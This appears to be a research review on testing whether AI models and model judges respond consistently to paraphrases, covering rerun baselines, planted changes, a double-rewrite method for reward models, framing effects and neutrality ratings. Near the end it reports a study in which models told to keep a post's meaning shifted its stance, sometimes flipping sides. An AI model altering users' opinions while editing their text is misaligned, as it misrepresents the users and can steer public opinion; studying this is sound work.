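If every flip in the first column is a correct response to a changed text, 18 of the 52 flips, about a third, are warranted. The tester would report a flip rate of 5.9%, although the subject's true rate on good paraphrases is 4%. Without the check, the tester would have reported 9.6%, and more than 60% of the flips would have been warranted.

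The accepted paraphrases in this example are 96.6% faithful, which is similar to the human agreement that Faghih and colleagues report. That small remainder has a large effect because faulty paraphrases cause flips much more often than good ones do. If m is the share of accepted paraphrases that changed the meaning, and f₁ and f₀ are the flip rates on changed and good paraphrases, the warranted share is

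m f₁ / (m f₁ + (1 − m) f₀)

This share also depends on the subject. The more consistent the subject is, the more of its apparent inconsistency comes from faulty paraphrases. Fewer than 10% of flips would be warranted for a subject that flipped on 20% of the good paraphrases, compared with 68% for one that flipped on only 1%.

Faghih and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They measured how often a model got the source question right but its majority answer to the paraphrases was wrong, or the reverse. When GPT-5 also had to approve the paraphrases, the rate barely changed for Llama 3 8B, from 13.7% to 13.1%, but fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. They rightly conclude that the instability persists under stricter checking, but about half of it disappeared for GPT-4.1 mini, one of the strongest models. That drop is about a dozen problems out of fewer than 1,000, so it could partly be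 chance. The stricter check may also have removed good paraphrases that were hard for the model.

Reading a random sample of accepted paraphrases is an inefficient way to find this problem. In the invented example, a sample of 50 would contain fewer than two faulty paraphrases on average and have about an 18% chance of containing none. The ProtectionBench researchers found no changes of meaning in the 50 paraphrases they read, but the true rate could still be about 5%.

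Reading every pair that produced a flip is more useful. The example has only 52, and 18 are faulty. The reader should see them mixed with pairs that did not flip, without knowing which are which, because someone who knows that the verdict changed may look harder for a reason. The other pairs also need checking, since a subject that gave the same verdict despite a change in meaning would appear consistent.

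### When the check is too strict

A stricter check can cause a test to miss a subject's sensitivity to wording. The paraphrases that pass most easily change only a word or two, and those are the least likely to reveal that sensitivity.

Suppose that 300 of the 900 good paraphrases are bold and 600 are timid. The subject flips on 10% of the bold ones and 1% of the timid ones, which gives 36 flips and an overall rate of 4%. If a cautious check rejects half of the bold ones and none of the timid ones, 21 of the remaining 750 paraphrases produce a flip, and the rate falls to 2.8%. The subject looks more consistent, although only the selection of paraphrases has changed.

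Sadanandan and Behzadan found that the pairs that produced a flip had a slightly lower average embedding similarity than those that did not (0.966 against 0.969). Raising the similarity threshold could therefore remove a somewhat larger share of the flips than of the stable pairs.

Some procedures let an unchanged text count as a paraphrase. AUGMENT kept the source sentence when none of its candidates passed the filters. A subject given the same sentence twice can change its verdict only by chance, so these items understate the effect of paraphrasing. Alkaeed and colleagues told their paraphraser to leave a question unchanged if it could not safely make the requested change, although they also had it retry when a version was nearly identical to the source. The cap that Faghih and colleagues put on shared words guards against unchanged texts more directly.

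Strict filters can also exclude the language of particular groups of users. AUGMENT's test of realism measured how predictable each paraphrase was to GPT-Neo, an older language model. For African American English, this test made the filters agree less with the human annotators, and *Say It Another Way* suggests that GPT-Neo may be biased against the dialect. Such a filter could remove the paraphrases that would show whether the model being tested treats speakers of the dialect differently.

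To see whether a meaning check is too loose or too strict, a tester can report the flip rate at several levels of strictness. If the flip rate falls as the check gets stricter, the check may be removing paraphrases that changed the meaning, or valid ones that reworded the original heavily. Reading a sample of the rejected paraphrases should show which.

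## Can the paraphraser's side effects be separated from the sensitivity being measured?

Paraphrases that pass an equivalence check can still have side effects. They share the paraphrasing model's style, and some slightly change the meaning. The subject's verdicts also vary by chance. *VoirDire* (2026), a paper on combining the scores of several model judges, describes the change in a judge's score after a rewrite as the sum of four parts: the effect of the intended change, the effect of accidental changes to the thing being judged, the effect of other unintended changes, and noise. The unintended parts don't have to be zero, but they must be small compared with the effect the tester wants to measure.

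Simple controls can estimate the noise and show whether the subject responds to content at all. The most developed method for cancelling the paraphraser's side effects is to rewrite each text twice.

### The rerun baseline

The simplest control is to present the same text again. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, did this with AI assistants that recommend products. They sent OpenAI and Anthropic models queries such as "best CRM" (software for keeping track of customers), let the models search the web, and recorded the recommended brands. To compare two sets of brands, A and B, they used the Jaccard similarity,

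|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of brands in both sets divided by the number in either. Two lists of five brands with three in common score 3/7, or 0.43.

When the researchers repeated a query word for word on the same day, the average similarity was 0.50 to 0.61, depending on the model and its settings. When they changed only the wording, for example from "best CRM" to "top CRM", it was 0.288, with a 95% interval of 0.215 to 0.361. Chance accounts for more than half of the gap between 0.288 and a perfect 1, but without the reruns a reader might attribute the whole gap to the wording.

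Similarity fell further, to 0.135, when the new query added a restriction, as in "CRM for SaaS startup under 50 people". A small software company may need a different product, so this drop is not evidence of inconsistency.

The main weakness is that the baseline comes from 50 queries and the paraphrase results from a separate set of about 20. Some queries may be much less stable than others. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), for example, one model judge gave the same verdict in all ten reruns on 92.5% of items, but had a flip rate of about 38% on the other items. If the 20 queries covered more crowded markets, their reruns would also have varied more. Jack and colleagues ran every paraphrase 20 times, so they could have calculated the baseline from those same queries.

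For yes-or-no verdicts, the usual correction is to subtract the rerun baseline from the flip rate. Suppose the subject says yes to the source text with probability a and to the paraphrase with probability b. The two verdicts differ with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Two runs of the source text differ with probability 2a(1 − a), and two runs of the paraphrase with probability 2b(1 − b). Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates gives

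a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) − ½[2a(1 − a) + 2b(1 − b)] = (a − b)²

The tester needs to rerun both the source text and the paraphrase. Suppose the subject model answers yes 70% of the time on the source text and 90% of the time on the paraphrase. Two runs of the source text then disagree 42% of the time, while a run of the source text and a run of the paraphrase disagree only 34% of the time. A tester who reran only the source text would wrongly conclude that rewording made the model more consistent. Two runs of the paraphrase disagree 18% of the time, so the average rerun disagreement for both texts is 30%, and the disagreement between the texts exceeds it by 4 percentage points.

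Squaring the difference between a and b also makes small effects look tiny. A paraphrase that lowers the chance of a yes from 95% to 85% adds only one percentage point to the flip rate. A tester with enough reruns to estimate a and b can report the unsquared difference as well.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) give the general version of this formula and apply the correction to 25 model judges. They presented 880 items under two differently worded instructions. Beyond the effect of reruns, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 points when the judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, but by only 3.4 points when they chose the more relevant of two passages.

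Noise can hide sensitivity to wording. One DeepSeek judge gave the same coherence rating 63.0% of the time when the instruction was identical and 62.8% of the time when it was reworded. The difference is almost zero, but the judge's ratings already differed on more than a third of identical prompts, so rewording had little consistency left to reduce. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore decline to interpret results for judges whose self-agreement is below 90%. When they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside agent software instead of calling it directly, its self-agreement on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured drop in agreement from rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4.

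A rerun baseline accounts only for random variation between runs. Nobody independently checked whether the *JudgeSense* instructions called for the same judgment, so some of the remaining inconsistency could come from differences in meaning.

### Rewording by rule

A tester could avoid the paraphraser's tendencies by using fixed rules instead of a model. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) partly take this approach in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*. They tested 23 models on three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages; and AMEGA, a set of questions about medical cases. For each benchmark, they made one version with synonyms and another with altered grammar.

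The language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote both versions. For the grammatical changes, a program identified the parts of each sentence and used rules to determine which changes were possible. For example, an active sentence could become passive only if it had a direct object and its main verb was not "have". The program chose one of the possible changes at random, and Llama then rewrote the sentence. The rules limited which changes Llama attempted, but not what it wrote. For the synonyms, the researchers relied on instructions to Llama.

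Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by an average of 7.72 points, compared with 1.64 for grammatical changes. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on sentence structure. But their printed example suggests that accuracy may have fallen because the paraphraser removed something the questions were testing. The example asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The paraphraser changed the correct answer from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, to "Ladder of necessities", although its instructions were to preserve technical terms. The original question partly tested whether a model knew that name.

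If this happened often, some of the 7.72 points don't reflect sensitivity to wording. The SQuAD results fit that explanation, because there the researchers told the paraphraser to leave the answer unchanged in the passage, and the two kinds of rewording had similar effects (3.38 and 2.72 points on a measure of overlap with the correct answer). The larger models' bigger losses on MMLU fit it too, since removing technical terms would hurt a model more if it had learned more of them. Neither pattern is proof, because the benchmarks differ in other ways and weak models that are close to guessing can't lose much accuracy. Counting the altered terms would be a more direct test.

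*perturber* (Tran, 2026), an IBM tool that offers 68 kinds of edit, separates rules from models more strictly. Its rule-based edits, such as using contractions, switching to British spelling and adding commas to large numbers, give exactly the same output each time they are run with the same settings. The tool also has 16 kinds of edit that call a model, including paraphrasing and restructuring sentences.

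Rule-based edits have almost no style of their own, and another researcher can repeat them exactly. But they can still change the meaning, as in the "100% indicted" iPhone example, and light edits such as replacing "do not" with "don't" are the least likely to reveal sensitivity to wording.

Another option is to have the same model also paraphrase a passage whose wording shouldn't matter, and compare the effects. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested whether model judges could find the step at which a recorded task went wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro paraphrased the reasoning either at that step or at the step before it. GPT-4.1 found the error in 61.1% of 285 unaltered records, in 62.5% when the paraphrase was at the error and in 59.3% when it was one step earlier. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy stayed between 58.2% and 58.9%. Because the same model wrote both paraphrases, a large difference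 in accuracy between them would have suggested that the judges were sensitive to the wording of the crucial step rather than to model-written text in general.

### Planted changes

If the model being tested ignores the text, it can pass any paraphrase test, so the tester also needs to make a change to the text that should alter the model's verdict.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) combined this control with a rerun baseline. The researchers asked model judges whether an AI agent had broken a written safety policy. A model reworded the policy, and three people checked that each rewording kept its rules, exceptions and threshold. The researchers also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, for example by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations".

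The checked rewordings flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rerun baseline. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one flipped 32–71%, nearly all from unsafe to safe. Even the smallest response to the lenient policy was more than three times the largest excess from rewording, so Weng and colleagues go too far in concluding that the judges respond to the two kinds of change with comparable strength and can't distinguish them. However, they deliberately included many cases that people label differently under strict and lenient standards, which probably increased the response to the lenient policy. A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, had no excess flips with the checked rewordings.

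Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, often missed deliberate changes when judging medical answers against a criterion. When the researchers replaced an answer designed to meet the criterion with one designed to violate it, the verdict changed in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they reversed the criterion and kept the answer, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. A paraphrase test alone might have made this judge look dependable.

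Another small model, Mistral 7B, wrote those reversals. The researchers checked them by hand, but some may still not have reversed the meaning, in which case an unchanged verdict could be correct. Planted changes therefore need a check that the right answer changed, which is the opposite of an equivalence check.

The size of the planted change matters too. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), a study of software that turns questions into database queries, found that checks using a model judge held back 70–90% of answers with planted errors. The full system held back only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the software produced on its own. Similarly, a subject that notices a reversed conclusion may overlook a missing "may", so deleting a single hedge would be a better control for the mistakes paraphrasers make.

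The planted edit should also change about as much wording as the paraphrase does. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that paraphrases sometimes altered a model's internal processing more than edits that changed the meaning did, because the edits differed in wording as well as content.

An accidental change in meaning can serve the same purpose as a planted one. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), a study of which papers models tend to cite, found that the results changed only for the two sets of paraphrases whose meaning had shifted. The researchers took this as evidence that their measure responded to content.

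The table gives invented flip rates for four subjects that have been through all three controls.

| Same text again | Paraphrase | Planted change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 60% | The subject responds to content and is stable across these paraphrases. |
| 5% | 6% | 8% | The subject barely responds to content, so its stability means little. |
| 30% | 31% | 40% | The subject is too erratic for a small effect of wording to show. |
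| 5% | 20% | 60% | The subject responds to something in the paraphrases, which could be the wording, the house style or a changed meaning. |

For the subject in the last row, these controls can't identify the cause.

### The double rewrite

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) developed a way to cancel a rewriter's side effects without listing them. They wanted to know how much an attribute, such as length or positive sentiment, affects the scores that reward models give a chatbot's responses. Developers use these scores to train the chatbot to produce better responses.

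Let R(y) be the score for a response y to a given prompt. Let W be 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it does not. Now imagine two versions of the same response, Y(1) and Y(0), that differ only in that attribute. The quantity Reber and colleagues want is the average treatment effect,

ATE = E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))]

where E stands for the average over all responses. They also calculate this average separately for responses that originally had the attribute (the ATT) and for those that lacked it (the ATU). The two can differ. Lengthening a short answer might add useful facts, while shortening a long one might remove only repetition.

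Nobody can observe both versions of a response, so the effect has to be estimated. The naive method compares different responses:

naive estimate = average R(y) where W = 1 − average R(y) where W = 0

This works badly if the two groups differ in other ways. If the positive reviews in a collection also contain fewer typos, the estimated effect of positive sentiment includes the effect of having fewer typos.

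A better method has a model rewrite each response to add or remove the attribute. Let Re(y, w) be the rewritten response, where w is the value of W that the rewriter aims for. The single-rewrite estimate averages these differences:

- for a response with the attribute, R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))
- for a response without it, R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y)

Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change the attribute and nothing else, but it also corrected typos. The single-rewrite estimate therefore compares a person's text, typos included, with a model's corrected text.

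Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite, restoring the original value of the attribute, and then compare the two model-written versions:

- for a response that originally had the attribute, R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))
- for a response that originally lacked it, R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The averages of these differences estimate the ATT and the ATU. Weighting them by the number of responses in each group gives the ATE.

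In one of their examples, they added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel. The first letter shouldn't affect a reward model's score, so the true effect of starting with a vowel should be close to zero.

| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe of" | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some of" | No | −5.6 |
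| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some of" | Yes | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite difference is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which could be misread as the reward model penalizing reviews that start with a vowel. The double-rewrite difference is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Both rewrites have corrected spelling, so the typos no longer affect the comparison.

### What the theorem guarantees

Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the right answer on average if two assumptions hold. They divide a response's features into the attribute W, features Z that the rewriter never changes (such as the topic), and features ξ that it may change (such as typos).

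- The changes to ξ must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o doesn't have to correct every typo, but it must be as likely to correct one when making a review positive as when making it negative.
- The score must be a sum, R = R₁(W, Z) + R₂(ξ). Correcting a typo must therefore add as much to the score of a positive review as to that of a negative one.

Let ξ′ be the changeable features after one rewrite and ξ″ those after two. For a response that originally had the attribute, the average difference is

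R₁(1, Z) + E[R₂(ξ″)] − R₁(0, Z) − E[R₂(ξ′)] = R₁(1, Z) − R₁(0, Z)

The two averages of R₂ are equal and cancel, which leaves the effect of the attribute. If the scores are also bounded and the responses are an independent random sample containing both kinds, then by the theorem the estimates are unbiased and √n-consistent. Quadrupling the number of responses therefore halves the typical error. This guarantee applies only to averages, so the difference for any one response may still be unreliable.

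Reber and colleagues call these conditions "merely sufficient". The theorem proves that imperfect rewrites can give a correct estimate, but a tester still has to find out whether a particular rewriter meets the conditions.

The proof also treats ξ′ and ξ″ as draws from the same distribution, so the second rewrite must not add to the side effects of the first. If the second rewrite polishes the text further and this raises the score by b, the estimated ATT is too high by b and the estimated ATU is too low by b. These errors cancel in the ATE only if the treated and untreated groups are the same size.

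### How well it worked

In the full experiment with vowels and typos, Reber and colleagues increased the share of misspelled words. As they did, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more and more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

A second experiment replaced the reward model with a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Length should have little effect on its output. The researchers selected about 9,000 reviews in different proportions, ranging from no relation between length and sentiment to every positive review being long and every negative one short. The naive estimate changed greatly as this relation strengthened. Both rewriting methods gave estimates close to zero, but the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative, while the double-rewrite estimate did not.

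The third experiment covered helpfulness, an attribute that should matter. The naive estimate of its effect rose as the researchers made helpful answers more likely to be complex. Both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate varied less. The true effect was unknown, so this experiment tests whether an estimate is stable but not whether it is correct.

The researchers then applied the method to widely used reward models. Many people believe that these models favor long responses simply for being long. The naive comparison supported this belief, but the double rewrite found much smaller effects. Reber and colleagues suggest that the apparent bias may come mainly from naive comparisons, in which longer responses also tend to be better in other ways. One reward model was designed partly to correct another's length bias, and the double rewrite showed less improvement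 than the naive comparison did.

This finding depends on what the rewriter does when asked for a longer answer. GPT-4o might add examples, explanations or padding, and a reward model could score each differently. Reber and colleagues accept that the instruction partly defines the attribute, so their result is about length as GPT-4o adds and removes it.

### Applying the method to paraphrase tests

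Reber and colleagues did not test paraphrasing, so it is an inference that their method applies to it. The simplest adaptation is to compare two paraphrases of the same source text. Both have the paraphraser's house style, so the style can't explain a difference in their results.

Comparing the paraphrases with each other measures sensitivity only among model-worded texts, so a tested model that favors polished writing can wrongly pass. The tester should therefore also compare the paraphrases with the source text.

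For yes-or-no verdicts, the two comparisons together give a rough estimate of how much the shared features matter. Suppose the tester makes both paraphrases directly from the source text. Each changes the probability of a yes by a shared amount s plus an independent amount that averages zero and has variance σ². Using the earlier formula, the average excess flip rates are

source text against paraphrase: s² + σ²

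paraphrase against paraphrase: 2σ²

where s² is averaged over the source texts. If the excess is 15 points between source texts and paraphrases and 6 points between paraphrases, the shared part is 15 − 3 = 12 points. Most of the measured sensitivity would then come from something all the paraphrases have in common. That could be their polish, but it could also be a caveat that all of them lost.

A tester can use the double rewrite more directly to study a single feature. To find out whether formality affects the marks for a school essay, the tester could have a model rewrite a formal essay informally, then rewrite that version formally, and compare the marks for the two rewrites. The difference would measure the effect of formality, but not of other kinds of rewording.

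Rewriting a text again does not restore a fact or caveat that the first rewrite removed. Another of Reber and colleagues' film reviews begins "My girlfriend once brought around The Zombie Chronicles". GPT-4o was asked to make it start with a vowel and changed the opening to "An ex-girlfriend". The second rewrite began "My ex-girlfriend", because nothing in the first rewrite indicated that the couple might still be together. The three versions scored −5.2, −5.2 and −5.1, so the change did little harm in that experiment. But if the question were whether the writer had a girlfriend, the correct answer for the original would differ from the correct answer for both rewrites, and comparing the two rewrites would not reveal the mistake.

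The double rewrite is least reliable when the attribute is confidence, because models' drift toward certainty can make the side effects depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, a model might rewrite the confident sentence "At one firm, standing desks reduced back pain" as the tentative "At one firm, standing desks may have reduced back pain", and then rewrite that as the confident "Standing desks reduce back pain." The last version drops the limit to one firm, which the tentative version keeps. If a judge scores these two versions differently, the method attributes the whole difference to confidence, though part of it may come from the broader claim. This breaks the first assumption, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

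Two checks can reveal some of these failures. The tester can compare the scores of the original and the rewrite of the rewrite. The two texts should have the same attribute and so, ideally, similar scores. Reber and colleagues found a clear shift in scores for sentiment, which showed that the rewriter had changed other things too. The tester can also add typos to only one group of texts, as in the vowel experiment, and if the estimate changes, the side effects are not canceling.

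Because people remember what they have read, each human subject should read only one version. The tester can then compare average ratings between groups, but can't count how many individuals would have changed their minds. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, a study needs about 250 readers per version for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

### No ground truth for a rewrite

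A counterfactual is the version of a text that differs only in the chosen attribute. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that "the quality of counterfactuals has no ground truth", so someone has to read the rewrites and judge whether they changed the right thing. They did not find this difficult, and they avoided data for which the attribute made little sense. For example, when GPT-4o was asked to vary the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it eventually produced a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square".

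More recent work leaves some of this judgment to models. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini rated rewrites from 1 to 10 on how well they changed the chosen feature and preserved everything else. GPT-5-mini had also written the rewrites, and the two models could miss the same errors.

The double rewrite can cancel a side effect that nobody has noticed, but it doesn't help testers decide which changes should count as side effects. If a paraphraser turns "my landlord threw me out" into "my landlord ended my tenancy", one reader may see only a calmer tone, while another may think the paraphrase leaves out how the landlord behaved.

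## Whose idea of neutral does a model apply?

"The bus was on time on 70% of days" and "The bus was late on 30% of days" describe the same record, but a council deciding whether to renew the operator's contract might react to them differently. A paraphraser that replaces one with the other keeps the facts but may still slant the text. To judge whether it has, a tester needs some idea of what neutral wording would be.

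### The framing problem

The best-known demonstration is Tversky and Kahneman's *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that a disease threatened to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. With program A, "200 people will be saved". Program B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 students, 72% chose A.

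Another group read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first program, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Most of this group chose the second program.

Psychologists call each description of the options a frame. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) treat a choice that reverses between frames as a violation of invariance, the principle that a rational choice should not depend on the frame. A paraphrase test relies on the same principle when it requires J(x) = J(p(x)).

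### What a choice of frame reveals

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that this principle is too simple. Two frames are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. But a reader can also draw evidence from which frame the speaker chose. Frames are "information equivalent" only if the reader can learn nothing relevant to the decision from that choice.

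In one of their experiments, some participants rolled a die with one black side and five white ones, and others rolled a die with five black sides and one white. They then described the results of six rolls. When each color had come up three times, 83% of the people whose die had one black side reported that it "came up black" three times out of six, compared with 36% of those whose die had five black sides. People tended to mention the color whose count was higher than they would have expected.

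A listener can reason backward from this habit. Suppose the listener thinks the two dice are equally likely and hears that black came up three times out of six. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the die has only one black side is

0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) ≈ 0.70

If the speaker reports three whites instead, and everyone who did not mention black mentioned white, the probability that the die is mostly white is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64) ≈ 0.21. The two reports are logically equivalent, but a listener reasons well by betting on a mostly white die after the first and a mostly black die after the second.

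The same argument works for any background fact C. If speakers are more likely to choose frame A when C is true, then hearing A should make a listener more confident of C than hearing B would:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C) implies P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

*Framing Effects and Rationality*, a later chapter by Sher and McKenzie, applies this to a treatment that 80% of patients survive. A doctor who mentions the 20% who die may be hinting that this is unusually high. Frames can also reveal an opinion. Participants who had read about an impressive research team were much more likely to report its success rate than participants who had read about an incompetent team with the same record.

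### Is it always reasonable to respond to a frame?

Even if a frame carries information, readers may be responding to something else. Leong and colleagues (2017) describe two rival explanations for why people prefer beef labeled "lean" to the same beef labeled by its fat content, neither of which involves the beef's quality. The word "lean" may have pleasant associations, or it may prompt people to look for favorable evidence first and so find more of it.

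Sher and McKenzie also accept that nobody yet knows whether their account explains the disease problem. In a preliminary experiment, 81% of the people who preferred the sure option described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble, so the frame did reveal a preference. But these participants could frame each option separately, whereas the original problem uses the same frame for both.

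*How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In its first experiment, 597 American adults read that girls and boys perform equally well at math. One version said that girls do "just as well as" boys, which makes boys the standard, and the other reversed the two. People who then named the standard group as naturally better at math also did better on a separate test of inferring a speaker's beliefs from such sentences (80% correct, against 70% for the others). This suggests that the wording influences people partly because they understand what it implies.

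A reader who understands a frame can still draw an unsound conclusion from it. The wording may reveal that the writer thinks boys are better at math, but the report's test scores are much stronger evidence, and they showed no difference. Some readers may have noticed the hint and rejected it. The share choosing boys differed between the two versions by 22 percentage points among people who said the comparison influenced their judgment, and by 42 points among everyone else.

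In a paraphrase test, readers can also misjudge the writer's attitude because the model, not the writer, chose the frame. If a bus manager wrote "on time on 70% of days" and a model changed it to "late on 30% of days", a reader might reasonably but wrongly infer that the manager is dissatisfied. An entailment check would pass this paraphrase because each statement implies the other. One remedy is to tell the subjects that a coin toss decided the wording. If they believe it, any remaining effect cannot come from what the wording suggests about the writer.

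### Models and Wikipedia's neutrality policy

A tester could instead use an existing written standard, such as Wikipedia's Neutral Point of View policy, which tells editors to avoid stating opinions as facts and to prefer nonjudgmental language, among other rules. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral Medium could apply the policy. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results describe an earlier generation.

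The test passages came from Wikipedia revisions in which an editor had rewritten text to remove bias. The models saw equal numbers of biased and corrected passages and classified each one. They were right 58% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and no combination of model and prompt exceeded 64%. Including the policy in the prompt did not significantly improve accuracy.

The models also made opposite mistakes. GPT-3.5 called 83% of the passages biased when it had no examples to follow, while Mistral Medium too often called biased passages neutral. Some errors came from reacting to a single strong word. For example, models marked one passage as biased although it only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a "hypocrite".

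These scores need some allowance for the difficulty of the task. Each correct answer reflects one editor's decision at one time, and the models did not see the rest of the article. The researchers did not have people classify the same passages, so there is no human score for comparison.

GPT-4 did better when it had to fix the bias. It rewrote 200 biased passages under four instructions and removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but those words made up only 37% of its removals. It added or removed about 14 words per passage, compared with the editors' four, and it mostly added words while the editors mostly deleted them. Telling it to change only what was necessary reduced the extra changes, but it then missed more of the words that the editors had removed. *Beyond Similarity* (2026), a more recent study, goes further by instructing models to leave a sentence alone if they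 cannot apply any of the supplied rules without outside information.

Ashkinaze and colleagues then showed pairs of rewrites to 147 online workers without revealing who had written which. The workers judged GPT-4's version more neutral about 70% of the time. They also judged it more fluent 61% of the time, and that fluency may have made it seem more neutral.

These results may mean that GPT-4 departed from the norms of Wikipedia's editors. In a passage about a language rarely used in Java, the editor changed only the word "Unfortunately". One of GPT-4's versions also changed "especially because" to "possibly because", which made the explanation less certain. In a photo caption that called the photographer "noted", one of its versions replaced that word with a longer phrase that was just as flattering.

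GPT-4 may instead have applied the policy more thoroughly than the editors did. One passage said that a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", a stronger claim. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services for" in another, and neither endorses the treatments.

The right reading is not always clear. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was also more faithful to the policy when it removed the word "gimmick" from a passage about a wrestler. But "gimmick" is wrestling fans' ordinary term for a performer's character, so the editor may have kept the word because they knew the subject. The workers' 70% preference can't settle this, because the workers were not Wikipedia editors. A panel of experienced editors comparing the same pairs would provide better evidence.

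### Newer models and the same definition

Newer models still differ in what they rate as neutral. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4 and Mistral Medium 3.5 rate 2,788 encyclopedia articles about politicians. Half came from Wikipedia and half from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok wrote. They gave every model the same definition of neutrality, based on Wikipedia's policy, and a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor".

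DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, and Claude rated 25% neutral. The models gave the same rating 24% of the time, but their ratings were within one point of each other 88% of the time. They seldom rated the same article as biased in opposite directions. They differed mainly in how much slant an article could have and still be rated neutral.

When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. They take this as a sign that their results do not depend on the definition they chose. It also suggests that the definition had little influence and that each model mostly applied a standard it had already learned. People did not rate the articles, so the study can't show which model's standard was closest to that of human readers.

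### Posts that changed during editing

A paraphraser is usually told to preserve a text's meaning, not to make the text neutral. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, found that models shifted opinions even when told to preserve meaning. They gave nine models human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics, and told them to keep "the user's voice and meaning". The experiment discussed here used Twitter posts, which the models had to improve, polish or make more engaging. Those requests allow more changes than a plain request to reword, which might cause smaller shifts.

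The researchers used five embedding models to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). They compared the text's embeddings with the average embeddings of human texts that people had labeled as for or against, and gave more weight to the more accurate models. The combined score identified the correct side of 86.6% of the labeled Twitter posts. The shift is the edited version's score minus the original's.

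In their main analysis, Tsirtsis and colleagues left out edited posts that seemed to have switched sides, because users would be unlikely to publish them. Among the rest, Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted posts toward "in favor" on five of the six Twitter topics and away from it on atheism. Most of the other models showed similar patterns.

The posts that switched sides also matter to a tester. The table shows what share switched, according to the classifier, for Gemma 3 12B and the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna.

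| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: for → against | Gemma 3 12B: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Abortion | 1.7% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

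Some of these switches are obvious. One sarcastic post pretended to be alarmed about cracking ice and ended with the hashtag "climatechangehoax". Ministral 3 8B turned it into a sincere warning with the hashtag "ClimateAction".

Other changes in score are less convincing. One person joked about being scared of becoming a vicar because people kept asking about it. Gemma 3 27B's version added "Send prayers", and the score for atheism fell from 0.231 to 0.061. Neither version gives an opinion about atheism, so the religious vocabulary probably caused the drop.

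House style could produce a consistent shift in the same way. If posts supporting feminism tend to be more polished than posts opposing it, polishing any post would raise its score, much as rewriting led classifiers to mistake Republicans for Democrats. But Tsirtsis and colleagues found that giving a model different political viewpoints changed the shifts in the expected direction. On abortion, a conservative viewpoint weakened or reversed the shift. The scores therefore respond to opinion, though style may still explain part of the shift.

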